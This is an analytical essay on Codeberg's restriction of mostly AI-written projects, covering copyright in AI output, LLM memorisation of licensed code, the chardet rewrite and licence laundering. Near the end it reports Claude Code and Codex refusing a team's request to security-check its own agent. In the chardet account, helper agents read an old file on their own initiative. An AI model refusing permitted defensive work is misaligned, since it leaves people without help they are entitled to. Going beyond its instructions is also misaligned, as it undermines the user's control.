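That possibility bothers Ronacher, who wants GitHub to face real competition, preferably from associations. To compete with GitHub, Codeberg would have to accept most of the software that GitHub accepts, and more and more of that software will involve LLMs. If Codeberg is instead a community with its own tools and a shared purpose, it can do without those projects. The case for neutrality is much stronger when developers can't avoid a host, and they can still easily leave Codeberg.

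### Where the sides disagree

Evidence can't settle what Codeberg ought to be, but much of the argument turns on matters of law and fact:

- whether anyone holds copyright in code that an LLM mostly wrote, and whether a free licence on it has any effect
- how often LLMs reproduce other people's code, and whether the uploader has to rule this out or the person alleging it has to prove it
- whether mostly generated projects contain more vulnerabilities or malicious code than the handwritten projects people actually upload, and how much difference human review makes
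- how much storage and computing generated projects use on Codeberg, and whether quotas would control it just as well
- whether people go on to use, maintain and improve generated programs, or abandon them
- whether moderators can tell which projects an LLM mostly wrote

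## Whether AI-written code has an owner who can license it

Part of Codeberg's copyright argument is that what an LLM writes may have no owner. The law now mostly supports this for code that an agent wrote and nobody edited. It is much less clear that the lack of an owner is a good reason to refuse the code.

### How a free licence uses copyright

A free licence gives the copyright owner's permission only to people who meet its conditions. A company that sells a modified GPL program without offering the source code doesn't have that permission, so the owner can sue it for copyright infringement. If nobody owns the program, the company doesn't need permission, and nobody has a right to sue it for ignoring the conditions.

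If the code has no copyright, the licence is unlikely to bind the company as a contract either. Version 3 of the GPL lets people receive and run a copy without accepting the licence. People who want to change or distribute the program accept it because copyright would otherwise stop them, so without copyright they have no reason to. A host could make everyone agree to terms before downloading, but that agreement wouldn't bind someone who got the code from somebody else.

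If no one owns the copyright in AI-written code, authors who use the MIT licence lose little, but authors who use the GPL can no longer require people who distribute the code to share its source, which is usually why they chose that licence.

### Germany and the European Union

Section 69a of the German Copyright Act protects a computer program if it is the result of its author's own intellectual creation. Courts may not apply any other test, such as quality or elegance. The wording comes from an EU directive, so the same standard applies across the EU. Protection covers the code and the preparatory design material, but not the ideas behind them. Human programmers meet the standard easily. In *Fash 2000* (2005), Germany's Federal Court of Justice presumed that a complex program is original enough, and left it to the defendant to show that it was trivial or copied.

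Section 69a has no special rule for AI. In February 2026, Munich's local court (AG München) considered whether AI output in general is protected by copyright, in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen*. The claimant had used an AI tool to make three logos for a website, and an acquaintance copied them. The claimant compared repeated prompting to a sculptor carving a little, checking the result and carving again. The acquaintance replied that someone who prompts an AI is more like a client who commissions a design.

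The court accepted that prompting can create copyright in principle. But the creative elements in the prompts must dominate the output so strongly that the whole thing counts as the person's own original creation, and the person who claims copyright has to prove it. None of the logos passed:

- For a picture of a laptop and a law book, the claimant had written a two-line request with no creative decisions in it.
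- For an envelope in front of a columned building, the claimant had written and tested a prompt of 1,700 characters. Most of it consisted of general wishes, such as a "modern, minimal" design, and it left the choice of shapes largely to the AI. The court saw no difference from a written order to a human designer.
- For a handshake with a bell, the claimant had picked one of four suggestions and then asked for many changes, such as a different skin colour and more delicate hands. The court treated these as minor adjustments to a design that the AI had already shaped.

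The court explained that copyright rewards creative choices, not effort, so neither the time and care put into the prompts nor paying for a premium version of the tool made a difference.

This was a local court ruling on logos, so it doesn't bind other courts and didn't apply section 69a. But the court relied on the EU-wide idea of an author's own intellectual creation, which section 69a also uses, and on what it considered the prevailing view among German legal scholars. A court deciding a case about code would probably start from the same idea and the same scholarly view.

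It might well be stricter. Most prompts for code describe what the program should do, for example "read bank statements in these three formats and flag duplicates", and copyright doesn't protect a program's function even when a person writes every line. A programmer who gives the agent a detailed design has a better claim, since section 69a covers design material and the finished code may reproduce parts of it. A claimant could also try to use the 2005 presumption, but the judges adopted it when people wrote all complex programs, and a defendant who can show that an agent wrote nine-tenths of the code has a good argument against it.

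### The United States

The leading American case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture and named an AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed that an author must be human. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

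The decision is narrow. Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit that enforces copyleft licences, told free-software developers not to panic. *SCOTUS Declines to Hear LLM-Backed AI Case Regarding Copyright* (Kühn, 2026) points out that Thaler had given up any claim to be the author through prompting and had accepted that nobody altered the picture afterwards. The court therefore didn't decide what a person who directs an AI might own, and it noted that people can hold copyright in work they make with an AI's help. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case leaves that ruling in place but doesn't endorse it.

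Kühn adds that free-software developers mostly use agents to change a large existing program, then rework the result creatively until it is fit to submit. Kühn expects copyright to cover that reworking. This is reassuring for projects like Linux, but Codeberg still accepts those. The clause applies mainly to programs that an agent wrote from the start, and Kühn concedes that agents can produce some software from prompts alone. Developers of a barred project can rely on Kühn's argument only if they have substantially reworked the output.

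The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) is the fullest official treatment of the questions that *Thaler* left open. It followed a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. The Office concluded that authors who use AI as an aid keep their copyright, and that human expression remains protected in a work that also contains AI-generated material. But it found that prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output of current tools to make them its authors. It would judge other human contributions case by case.

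Someone can still acquire rights by editing the output or by combining pieces of it creatively. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* gives the example of a film, which keeps its copyright as a whole even if some of the special effects are AI-generated. In code, a developer who restructures a generated function may own the changes, while one who only renames a variable probably doesn't. A developer who works out an original way to fit a dozen generated modules together may own that arrangement but not the modules, and owns neither if the agent planned the arrangement.

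The Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology of the time, so one could argue that newer tools deserve a different answer. Current agents follow detailed instructions more closely than the tools of January 2025 did. They also make many more decisions on their own, and can spend hours planning, coding and testing from one paragraph of instructions. A developer who gives an agent such brief instructions has less control over how the code is written than before, even if the program does exactly what they asked for.

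A pending case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, could test the Office's position on prompts. Jason Allen made a prize-winning picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, with the image generator Midjourney and then edited it in Photoshop. He entered more than 624 prompts, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Office refused to register the picture, and Allen sued in Colorado in September 2024.

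Allen argues that the Office applies a double standard by granting photographers copyright even when chance or the camera produces something unexpected, while expecting AI users to control every expressive detail. The government answers that Allen's prompts were ideas and that Midjourney determined how they were expressed. It adds that Allen could have registered the Photoshop work by disclaiming the AI-generated parts, but refused to. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, which sets out these arguments, predicts that a court will rule for the first time on how much creative direction is enough for copyright.

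The government filed its main brief in January 2026, and McBrayer, a law firm, expected a decision by the end of September. The case was still open when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) appeared on 7 July, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If Allen wins, developers who direct an agent closely will have a stronger claim to its output, though those who type one paragraph and publish whatever comes back would gain much less. An appeal would go to a different court from the one that decided *Thaler*, so American appeals courts could disagree.

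By December 2026, the position was roughly as follows. The German column rests mostly on one local court's decision about logos.

| What a person contributed | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond starting the AI | No copyright, settled since *Thaler* | No copyright, according to AG München |
| Prompts only | No copyright in the Copyright Office's view, but *Allen* is pending | Only if the prompts' creative elements dominate the output |
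| Creative edits to the output | Copyright in the edits | Possible if the edits shape the result |
| Creative arrangement of generated parts | Copyright in the arrangement, but not in the parts | AG München did not have to decide |
| Handwritten code | Copyright, if original | Copyright, if original |

### What AI companies' terms give the user

A contract with an AI company doesn't guarantee that users of a coding agent own the code it produces, though they sometimes assume it does. OpenAI and Anthropic have long assigned customers the companies' own rights in the output, but only "if any" exist. If the law gives nobody copyright in a piece of code, the AI company has no right to transfer, and a contract between two parties can't create one that everyone else has to respect.

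Thaler's case shows the same limit. Thaler argued, among other things, that he owned the picture as an employer owns an employee's work. The appeals court rejected this because an employer's ownership requires a human author, as Ham recounts in a blog post on AI-generated works.

The assignment is still useful, because it stops the AI company from claiming the code later. A commenter in *Codeberg seems to ban vibecoded Projects; reason might be german copyright law*, an online discussion, guessed that Codeberg was partly worried about model owners making such claims. A participant in *Common legal questions around LLMs?*, a thread about a possible AI policy for the main Haskell compiler, noted that some assignments seem to depend on the user obeying the provider's terms, so a later violation might undo them after the code has gone into a project. This probably wouldn't affect ownership of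 unedited output in the United States, because there were no rights to lose.

AI companies could also restrict what people do with the output. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many well-known free-software projects, checked the terms of several AI tools for restrictions that would follow the code and conflict with the definition of open source. Its *Generative Tooling Terms Reviewed* lists the public terms for several versions of GitHub Copilot as having no such restrictions as of August 2026, although the foundation hasn't yet adopted the results as official guidance. Developers can therefore use at least some popular tools without the terms preventing them from releasing the code as free software. But the absence of restrictions doesn't give them copyright in the code, which a copyleft licence needs.

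### A GPL program with 9,000 generated lines

Suppose a developer publishes a 10,000-line invoicing program under the GPL. An AI agent wrote 9,000 of the lines from ordinary feature requests, and the developer never edited them. The developer wrote the other 1,000 by hand, including a 400-line module that calculates taxes. A company that sells closed-source accounting software is interested in the program.

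If the company copies only a generated module, such as the 1,500 lines that read bank statements, the developer probably can't stop it from removing the GPL notice, keeping its source code secret and selling the result. The US Copyright Office doesn't count the developer's prompts as authorship, and a US claim to the arrangement of the whole program wouldn't help because the company took only one piece. In Germany, the developer would have to prove that creative elements in the prompts dominated the module, which is hard when the prompts are a list of bank formats.

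If the company copies the handwritten tax module, the developer can enforce the GPL in full, provided the module is original enough for copyright. The company must either stop distributing its product with the module inside or comply with the licence and offer the source code of the combined program. It may also owe damages for past sales. The company can't defend itself by arguing that an LLM could have written the same module, because that would limit copyright to work that no person or machine could recreate. A court rejected a similar argument from a defendant accused of copying work by someone named Vedros, according to Reed Smith's *This Is Not the Defense You're Looking For*.

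The developer may have more trouble proving who wrote what. An American developer normally has to register the copyright before suing. Carlton Fields' *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* calls registration "deceptively easy", because the applicant can disclaim the AI-generated code in a single phrase without marking individual lines. But in court, the developer has to show that the company copied the human part. The Git history helps if the developer recorded handwritten changes separately from the agent's. If every change appears under the developer's name, the company can argue that the tax module was generated too.

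If the company copies the whole program, it also copies the 1,000 handwritten lines, so it needs the developer's permission. The GPL grants that permission only if the company releases the entire modified program on the same terms, including the generated parts. The handwritten lines can therefore protect the other 9,000 in practice, even though nobody owns those.

But this works only while the company keeps the handwritten lines. It can delete them, write its own code for the same functions and use the remaining 9,000 lines as it likes. With a capable agent, the company may be able to replace 1,000 lines of routine code quickly, but it could need much longer if those lines contain years of knowledge about tax law. The strength of the developer's copyleft therefore depends on how hard the handwritten part is to replace, and the line count is only a rough guide to that.

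Editing would also improve the developer's position. If the developer had substantially rewritten 3,000 of the generated lines, scattered across every module, the company would have to find and remove human work throughout the program. At some point, complying with the GPL or starting from scratch would be cheaper.

### Whether code without an owner belongs on Codeberg

The example supports Codeberg's claim that the licence on a mostly generated project may have little effect. But this justifies refusing the project only if code that nobody owns is unsuitable for the site. Codeberg's rules suggest it is suitable, since they accept public-domain declarations such as the Unlicense. Laoutaris writes in a personal blog post, *Codeberg*, that the association widened its terms in late 2025 and now welcomes public-domain content.

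Anyone can run, study, change and share a generated program that nobody owns, just as they can a handwritten program under the Unlicense. The Unlicense combines a broad permission with a surrender of whatever copyright the author has. An uploader who applies it to generated code gives up any rights they have, and if there are none, the code was already free. The uploader therefore doesn't have to settle who owns the program before making it safe to reuse, at least as far as their own rights are concerned.

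Codeberg has a better argument against projects that claim more rights in their licence than the law gives them. Some people who see a GPL file in the invoicing program will believe that the developer can enforce its conditions on all 10,000 lines. Another developer who wants to reuse the bank-statement module in an MIT-licensed program may decide against it or switch that program to the GPL, though the law requires neither. Volunteers may contribute to the invoicing program because they expect that no company can make a closed version of it. They keep the rights in their own contributions, but a company could still use the rest in a closed program.

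People who only want to use the code are harmed modestly, since they have more freedom than the notice suggests. Contributors have more reason to complain. Codeberg could address the problem by requiring an accurate notice, with the Unlicense or something similar on unedited generated code, while letting the developer keep the GPL for handwritten files. Codeberg already sometimes tolerates projects with imperfect licensing, for example because of their age, and asks their owners to send a formal request. Requiring a label would be a smaller step than a ban, though it would rely on authors knowing and admitting which files an agent wrote.

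The loss of copyleft is a more serious concern for free software. Kühn describes copyleft as a way to use existing copyright law to achieve what its supporters couldn't get from legislators. If agents write a growing share of new software, that method will cover less of it. Businesses face the same loss of copyright protection, but Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are documenting what their engineers contribute and relying more on trade secrets. Free-software projects can keep records too, but they can't treat published source code as a secret. Some commentators want a new kind of right for such software, a question raised in Bloomberg Law's *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (2026). But a right that let projects enforce copyleft on generated code would also let companies restrict the use of theirs.

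Still, this is a weak reason for Codeberg to refuse a project. Codeberg accepts MIT-licensed programs, and any company may make a closed version of those, so it can hardly object to the same outcome for a generated program whose author never wanted copyleft. The concern matters only for projects that promise copyleft and can't enforce it. Refusing those projects doesn't restore the copyleft either, because moving the code to GitHub doesn't give it an owner.

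Copyright is national, so a program can lack an owner in the United States and have one elsewhere, which complicates both sides of the argument. British law treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, although the government has considered abolishing this rule. Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* reports that India's Copyright Office has taken the view that AI-generated work can get copyright as long as a human is the author. The office rejected an application that named Thaler's system DABUS as the author after Thaler refused to change the application.

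A company might therefore be free to copy the bank-statement module in Chicago but need a licence for it in London. This is a good reason to include a licence file with generated code rather than assume it is all in the public domain. The file does little for the developer where no copyright exists, but it protects users where somebody might own the code. A permissive licence or the Unlicense is the simplest choice because it gives users much the same freedom everywhere. Under the GPL, they would have to work out where its conditions bind them.

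However, an uploader can only give away their own rights. If the model reproduced part of another programmer's work, that programmer still owns that part, and neither the Unlicense nor an accurate label makes it free to use.

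## Whether AI-written code carries other people's code and licence terms

Someone who uploads a generated program to Codeberg may be sharing another programmer's code without knowing it. This worry combines three complaints: the AI company may have trained its model on code without permission, the model may reproduce some of that code, or somebody may use the model to rewrite a particular program and escape its licence. These complaints raise separate legal questions. For example, a model trained with every author's consent can still reproduce a GPL function without its licence, and unlawful training does not prevent a model from writing an original function.

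### Whether companies may train on the code

AI companies copy code when they collect and process it for training. In the United States they defend this as fair use, an exception to copyright that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The main rulings so far concern books and legal texts. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta in cases brought by book authors, although one judge said such copying would often be illegal.

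On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't decide whether companies may train LLMs on public code. EU law has an exception for text and data mining that lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that right.

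This has little bearing on Codeberg's clause. The AI company did the copying during training, so it would normally be liable, and a ruling against it wouldn't show that any program on Codeberg contains someone else's code.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Training an LLM adjusts billions of numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model doesn't keep the training files themselves, but if it has seen a passage often enough, it may be able to predict the whole passage, one token after another. Storing training material closely enough to reproduce it is called memorisation.

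The usual test for memorisation is to give the model the beginning of a file from its training data and compare its continuation with the real one. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls an exact match "discoverable" memorisation. But code can also match because it is predictable. Most programmers would complete a function called `is_leap_year` in nearly the same way, whether or not they had seen one before.

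Researchers therefore need to test whether a model reproduces passages from its training data more often than similar passages from outside it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compared 3,000 passages of each kind. The model reproduced both at the same rate, so its reproduction of the training passages was no evidence of memorisation.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same model, only one of which had gone through the training stage that included the code being tested. Each test gave both versions the opening line of a 10-to-50-line function with distinctive logic, plus up to 250 tokens of the code before it. Across four open models and five programming languages, the trained version reproduced 0.3% to 1.0% of functions nearly word for word when the other version did not.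 In one set of Python functions, the trained version reproduced 1.6%, but the other version also reproduced 1.2%.

Meeus and colleagues also looked for generated functions that behave like the original without resembling its text. A coding agent ran each pair on about ten inputs and compared the results. By this test, the models had memorised another 0.3% to 3.4% of functions that a text comparison missed. That would worry a company with a secret trading algorithm, but it matters less for copyright, which doesn't cover what a function does.

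Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. The Python functions that one model reproduced closely had an average of 4.8 near-duplicates in that data, compared with 0.2 for functions it reproduced in neither text nor behaviour. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models not specific to code. Comma, an open model, correctly continued about 1% of passages that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% of those that occurred at least ten times, although the second group had only 26 passages.

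Licence texts are among the most duplicated passages in public code, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that code models memorise them far more often than any other type of snippet. A model may therefore have memorised the GPL and still omit it when it outputs a GPL-licensed function.

### How often LLMs reproduce licensed code

*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring what worries Codeberg. The researchers collected 4,187 Python functions from widely reused open-source files with a clear licence. They gave 14 LLMs the beginning of each file and the function's name and description, then asked for the rest of the function. When a model produced a close copy, they asked it which licence applied.

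They counted an answer as a close copy only if the original was longer than ten lines and had several decision points, the two texts were more than 60% similar, and at least one comment was identical. They tested this threshold on 10,000 functions that a test model had never seen, and none of its answers met it. They then showed 33 pairs that did meet it to five developers and three lawyers, who on average ruled out independent creation in 32 of them.

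| Model | Close copies | Copies of copyleft code | Copyleft licences named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B | 91 (2.17%) | 4 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 1 | 0 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 0 | 0 | – |

Most of the copied functions had permissive licences, usually Apache-2.0. Omitting the notices these licences require is still a breach, but an uploader who learns of it can add them. Copyleft code in an MIT-licensed program is harder to fix, because the uploader has to replace the function or change the program's licence. GPT-4o named the right licence for 85% of the permissive functions it copied and for none of the copyleft ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out answers that would reveal copying of copyleft code.

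These models are two years old, and the rates for current agents could be higher or lower. Larger models memorise more, but developers can remove duplicates from the training data and block outputs that match public code.

The prompts also make copying much more likely than in ordinary use, because someone who asks an agent to import bank statements doesn't paste in the first lines of a famous file. Even with such a prompt, the test model closely copied only 24 of 10,000 randomly chosen functions from its own training data, or 0.24%. The table's rates are therefore better evidence that LLMs can copy licensed code than of how often they do it for a typical Codeberg user.

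### From one function to a whole program

A small rate of close copying per function can still mean a large risk for a whole program. If each function independently has a probability *p* of being a close copy, the chance that a program with *n* functions contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the 9,000 generated lines of the invoicing program in the previous section make up 300 functions. At GPT-4o's rate, *p* is 0.0112, so the chance of no close copy is 0.9888^300, or about 3%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 97%, and the program would contain three or four close copies on average. If *p* is 0.24%, the chance of at least one falls to 51%, and if *p* is 0.01%, it falls to 3%. The result depends almost entirely on *p*, which neither study measured for current agents working on ordinary requests.

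The assumption of independence is also rough, because copying is concentrated in a small share of prompts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* had models answer each prompt ten times, and one of them, Comma, reproduced a long passage in 2.15% of its answers. If the answers had been independent, about 20% of prompts would have led to at least one such passage. Only 3.1% did, and about 70% of the answers to those prompts contained one.

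Copied functions may cluster in the same programs. An agent that writes a driver for an obscure device may draw on the only public driver several times, while an agent that writes a to-do list can blend thousands of examples. At the same average rate of copying, clustering means that fewer programs contain copies, but those programs contain more of them.

A close copy isn't necessarily an infringement. The copied code may be too simple for copyright, the task may dictate its form, or its licence may allow copying as long as the copyright notice is kept. Code can also infringe without looking similar. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, gives the example of an LLM that translates a Python program into Lisp, another programming language. The two programs would share little text, but most people would agree that the second derives from the first.

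### What courts have said about reproduced material

The most relevant German ruling concerns song lyrics. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour. It thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It found that both the model and ChatGPT's answers contained copies of them, and that the exception for text and data mining didn't cover this. The court held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rather than the users, because the users' prompts had been simple. OpenAI appealed.

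If higher courts accept this reasoning, it could apply to a model that has memorised a GPL function, provided the function is original enough. It wouldn't protect the person who uploads that function, because publishing it on Codeberg is a separate act. Under German law, the copyright owner can demand that the uploader stop, even if the uploader didn't know where the code came from. *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025) also concludes that users must check generated code for other people's rights. It mentions Microsoft's promise to protect users of its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, if somebody sues them, which may help the uploader with the cost of a lawsuit but doesn't give anyone else permission to use the code.

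In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot in *Doe v. GitHub*. One of their main arguments was that Copilot reproduced their code without their names and licence terms. American law forbids people to remove such information when they know, or have reason to know, that this will help conceal an infringement.

The judge dismissed this claim in 2024. He held that the law applies only to identical copies, and found that the programmers hadn't shown Copilot producing any of their own code. A study they relied on had found that Copilot rarely reproduced memorised code unless prompted with long excerpts from the original. The judge let them continue with a claim that the companies had breached open-source licences, and allowed an immediate appeal on whether the copies must be identical. If copies don't have to be identical, the claim would no longer fail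 just because an LLM had renamed a few variables. The rule about knowledge would still protect most uploaders who copied by accident.

### The chardet rewrite

chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a text uses, so that other programs can display it properly. Mark Pilgrim created it in 2006 by adapting code from Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, and it inherited Mozilla's LGPL, a milder relative of the GPL. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and Blanchard wrote in 2021 that he would change the licence if he could.

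On 2 March 2026 Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0, which the project's *Changelog* (2026) calls a "ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite". He had produced it in five days with Claude. It was 41 times faster than version 6 and more accurate. Because it kept the old name, the library's users would get it with their next update. chardet has more than 130 million downloads a month.

Pilgrim broke more than a decade of public silence to object. Corbet reports that Pilgrim argued the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because they had had "ample exposure" to the old code and adding "a fancy code generator" didn't give them any new rights.

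His argument refers to clean-room rewriting, the traditional way to replace a program without copying it. One team studies the original and writes down what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original's source code, writes a new program from that description. Compaq used this method in 1982 to build computers compatible with IBM's. If the two programs are similar, the separation between the teams is good evidence that the second team didn't copy.

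Blanchard replied that a clean room is "a means to an end" and that he had reached the same end differently. He had started from an empty repository and told Claude not to use LGPL or GPL code. JPlag, a tool universities use to detect plagiarism in programming assignments, measured at most 1.3% similarity between versions 6 and 7.

He later published a full log of what Claude had seen, which Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, summarises. It shows how far the process was from a clean room:

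- Claude had trained on chardet. Without looking anything up, it could describe much of the old design, although it forgot some components and invented names for others.
- Blanchard told Claude to consult three old files, which he had written almost entirely himself.
- Two days after Claude had finished the detection engine, its helper agents read another old file in full on their own initiative. Git attributes 510 of that file's 567 lines to Blanchard and 32 to Pilgrim.
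- Claude didn't open the files that contained the old detection methods.

Blanchard concedes that he should have set stricter limits, but maintains that version 7 is an independent work. His strongest evidence is the design. The old program ran dozens of detectors side by side and chose the result with the highest confidence, while the new one passes the text through twelve successive stages that gradually rule out encodings. JPlag's three matches were an import list, some routine command-line code and a false positive. His finding that Git attributes no line of version 7 to Pilgrim is much weaker evidence, because Git can only trace lines that survive more or less unchanged.

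American courts would probably apply a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A court first removes everything that copyright doesn't protect, such as elements dictated by the task or by efficiency, and then compares what is left. Pilgrim's point about exposure helps show that Blanchard and Claude could have copied the old program, but Pilgrim would also have to show that protected parts of it survive in the new one. The published comparison makes that look difficult. Blanchard points out that no court has yet ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite, and Corbet expected the new licence to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers.

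Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which is practically equivalent to a public-domain declaration. He says the change avoids the question of whether anyone can own AI-generated code. chardet (2026) now describes even the original 7.0.0 release as "0BSD-licensed".

### What a low similarity score is worth

Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested the kind of evidence Blanchard first offered. They gave coding agents six copyleft Python projects and asked for rewrites in the same language. The agents had the complete original to work from, unlike Claude in most of the chardet sessions, and no human edited the result.

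In the main experiment, the agents rewrote each project from the ground up nine times. The first draft took a median of 30 minutes. Of the 54 rewrites, 46 passed tests that compared their behaviour with the original's, and 42 scored below 25% for similarity on JPlag. Programs with nothing in common scored up to 10.5%, and 22 rewrites scored no higher than that against their own original. A low score therefore can't rule out that the agent worked directly from the old code.

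The scores also varied widely between attempts at the same task. One agent rewrote the same project three times and got 48%, 2% and 39%. Someone who wants their rewrite to look independent could run the agent a few times and publish the version with the lowest score.

chardet's 1.3% is lower than the score of any rewrite in the study, the lowest of which was 1.8%. That fits Blanchard's account, but the gap is too small and the projects too different to prove it. Moumoula and colleagues conclude that only a record of the session, with its prompts, logs and files, can show what the agent had access to. Blanchard's log is therefore better evidence than his similarity scores, even though it includes facts that hurt his case.

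Better detectors don't yet solve the problem. In *Launder-Bench* (2026), Hu, Pu and colleagues had an agent describe what a program does, then hid the source code and had the agent build a new program from the description. The best detector that worked on every program scored 0.66 at telling whether two programs shared an origin, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. It picked the true source out of 20 candidates 22% of the time. In only 1% of cases, it both picked the true source and rated the new program as closer to that source than independent programs of the same kind were.

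*Launder-Bench* counts all of these rewrites as "derived" because the researchers know where they came from, but a court might disagree. Writing a description and then working only from it is much like clean-room development, except that the model may have memorised the original during training.

### Whether this is licence laundering

Codeberg's complaint about licence laundering concerns copyleft code that an LLM "generates" from its training data. When SourceHut announced its own restrictions, it cited chardet as an example of getting around copyleft. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls the chardet rewrite a textbook case of copyleft laundering, but stresses that nobody has established that it works legally.

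If an LLM reproduces protected copyleft code, the licence still applies, but the next person to use the code has no way of knowing about the licence conditions. Codeberg is right that this harms both the original author and the people who reuse the code.

If an agent writes new code that does the same job, the original author has probably lost no legal right. The free-software movement itself has relied on the freedom to rewrite programs since the GNU project wrote its own versions of Unix tools. But rewriting a program used to take months, which discouraged companies from replacing a copyleft program just to escape its licence. Blanchard himself accepts that AI has made copyleft harder to enforce in practice. Even if nobody has broken the law, copyleft authors have lost a valuable practical protection.

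Codeberg's clause does little to prevent such rewrites. Someone who wants a permissive version of a copyleft library can publish it elsewhere, and most people who generate a photo sorter aren't trying to replace any particular program. Codeberg might not exclude chardet either. The clause seems to cover it, because Claude wrote nearly all of version 7, but the informal guidelines say that projects with a "significant pre-LLM history" are unlikely to be affected.

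### Human copying and the Developer Certificate of Origin

Critics can reply that human programmers also paste functions from websites, reuse work from former employers and forget where snippets came from. Codeberg has never asked them to prove that every line is theirs. The makers of Starcoderdata, a large training dataset, tried to exclude copyleft projects, but Xu and colleagues found that copyleft code remained, often because a file's licence differed from its repository's.

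Someone who pastes a function from a GPL program has seen where it came from, but an LLM's output normally comes with no indication of its origin.

Software can supply some of that warning. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents an add-on for Copilot that searches the web for code resembling the output and reports the matching code's licence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster search that finds likely sources even after variables have been renamed, but it needs the model's training data, which most AI companies keep secret. These checks are useful for catching near-verbatim copies, which are also the clearest infringements, but much less useful for catching thorough rewrites.

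Many free-software projects rely on a promise instead. The Linux developers introduced the Developer Certificate of Origin in 2004, after a company called SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to each change. By doing so, they certify that one of the following is true:

- they wrote the change, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence
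- it is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable free licence
- somebody else who certified the same thing gave it to them, and they haven't changed it

Projects disagree about whether a contributor can honestly sign this for AI output. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, decided in 2025 that they can't because the legal status of the output is too unclear, so it refused AI-generated contributions. Linux allows them, but its rules forbid AI agents from adding the line and require the person submitting the change to review it, check the licensing and sign in their own name. The software company Red Hat has also defended signing, arguing that the certificate never required every line to be somebody's personal creative work.

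Red Hat's argument works well for code that nobody owns, but less well for code that someone else owns. A contributor who has read the change, run a similarity check and found nothing can reasonably say that they know of no problem. That statement gives little assurance if the contributor never looked at the code.

In Linux, the certificate also depends on a maintainer, who reads each change a contributor signs, can ask where it came from and can refuse it. A one-person project on Codeberg would have no separate maintainer to do this, so people who download the program would have only the author's word for where the code came from.

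## Whether mostly AI-written software is less secure

The second reason in Codeberg's clause is that mostly AI-written projects have few safeguards against harmful code. Someone who installs a program that only its author has seen has to trust the author about security too. Tests of LLMs from 2025 and 2026 support a version of Codeberg's claim, but they mostly concern accidental flaws, and the clause may be about malware.

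### What counts as harmful code

As Browne pointed out, coding agents usually refuse to write malicious code, such as a photo converter that secretly sends the user's saved passwords to a stranger. An attacker can still write it by hand or try an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the AI company's supervision. Refusals can also hinder defence. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a team that asked Claude Code and Codex to check the security of its own open-source agent. Both refused, so the team used two open-weight models instead.

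A ban on AI-written projects does little against malware. Codeberg could already remove it, and people who upload password stealers are unlikely to admit that an LLM wrote them.

A vulnerability can be as simple as a missing check. A photo-sharing site may check that visitors have logged in but not that the album they request belongs to them. The site works well in normal use, but any logged-in user can see strangers' photos by changing a number in the web address.

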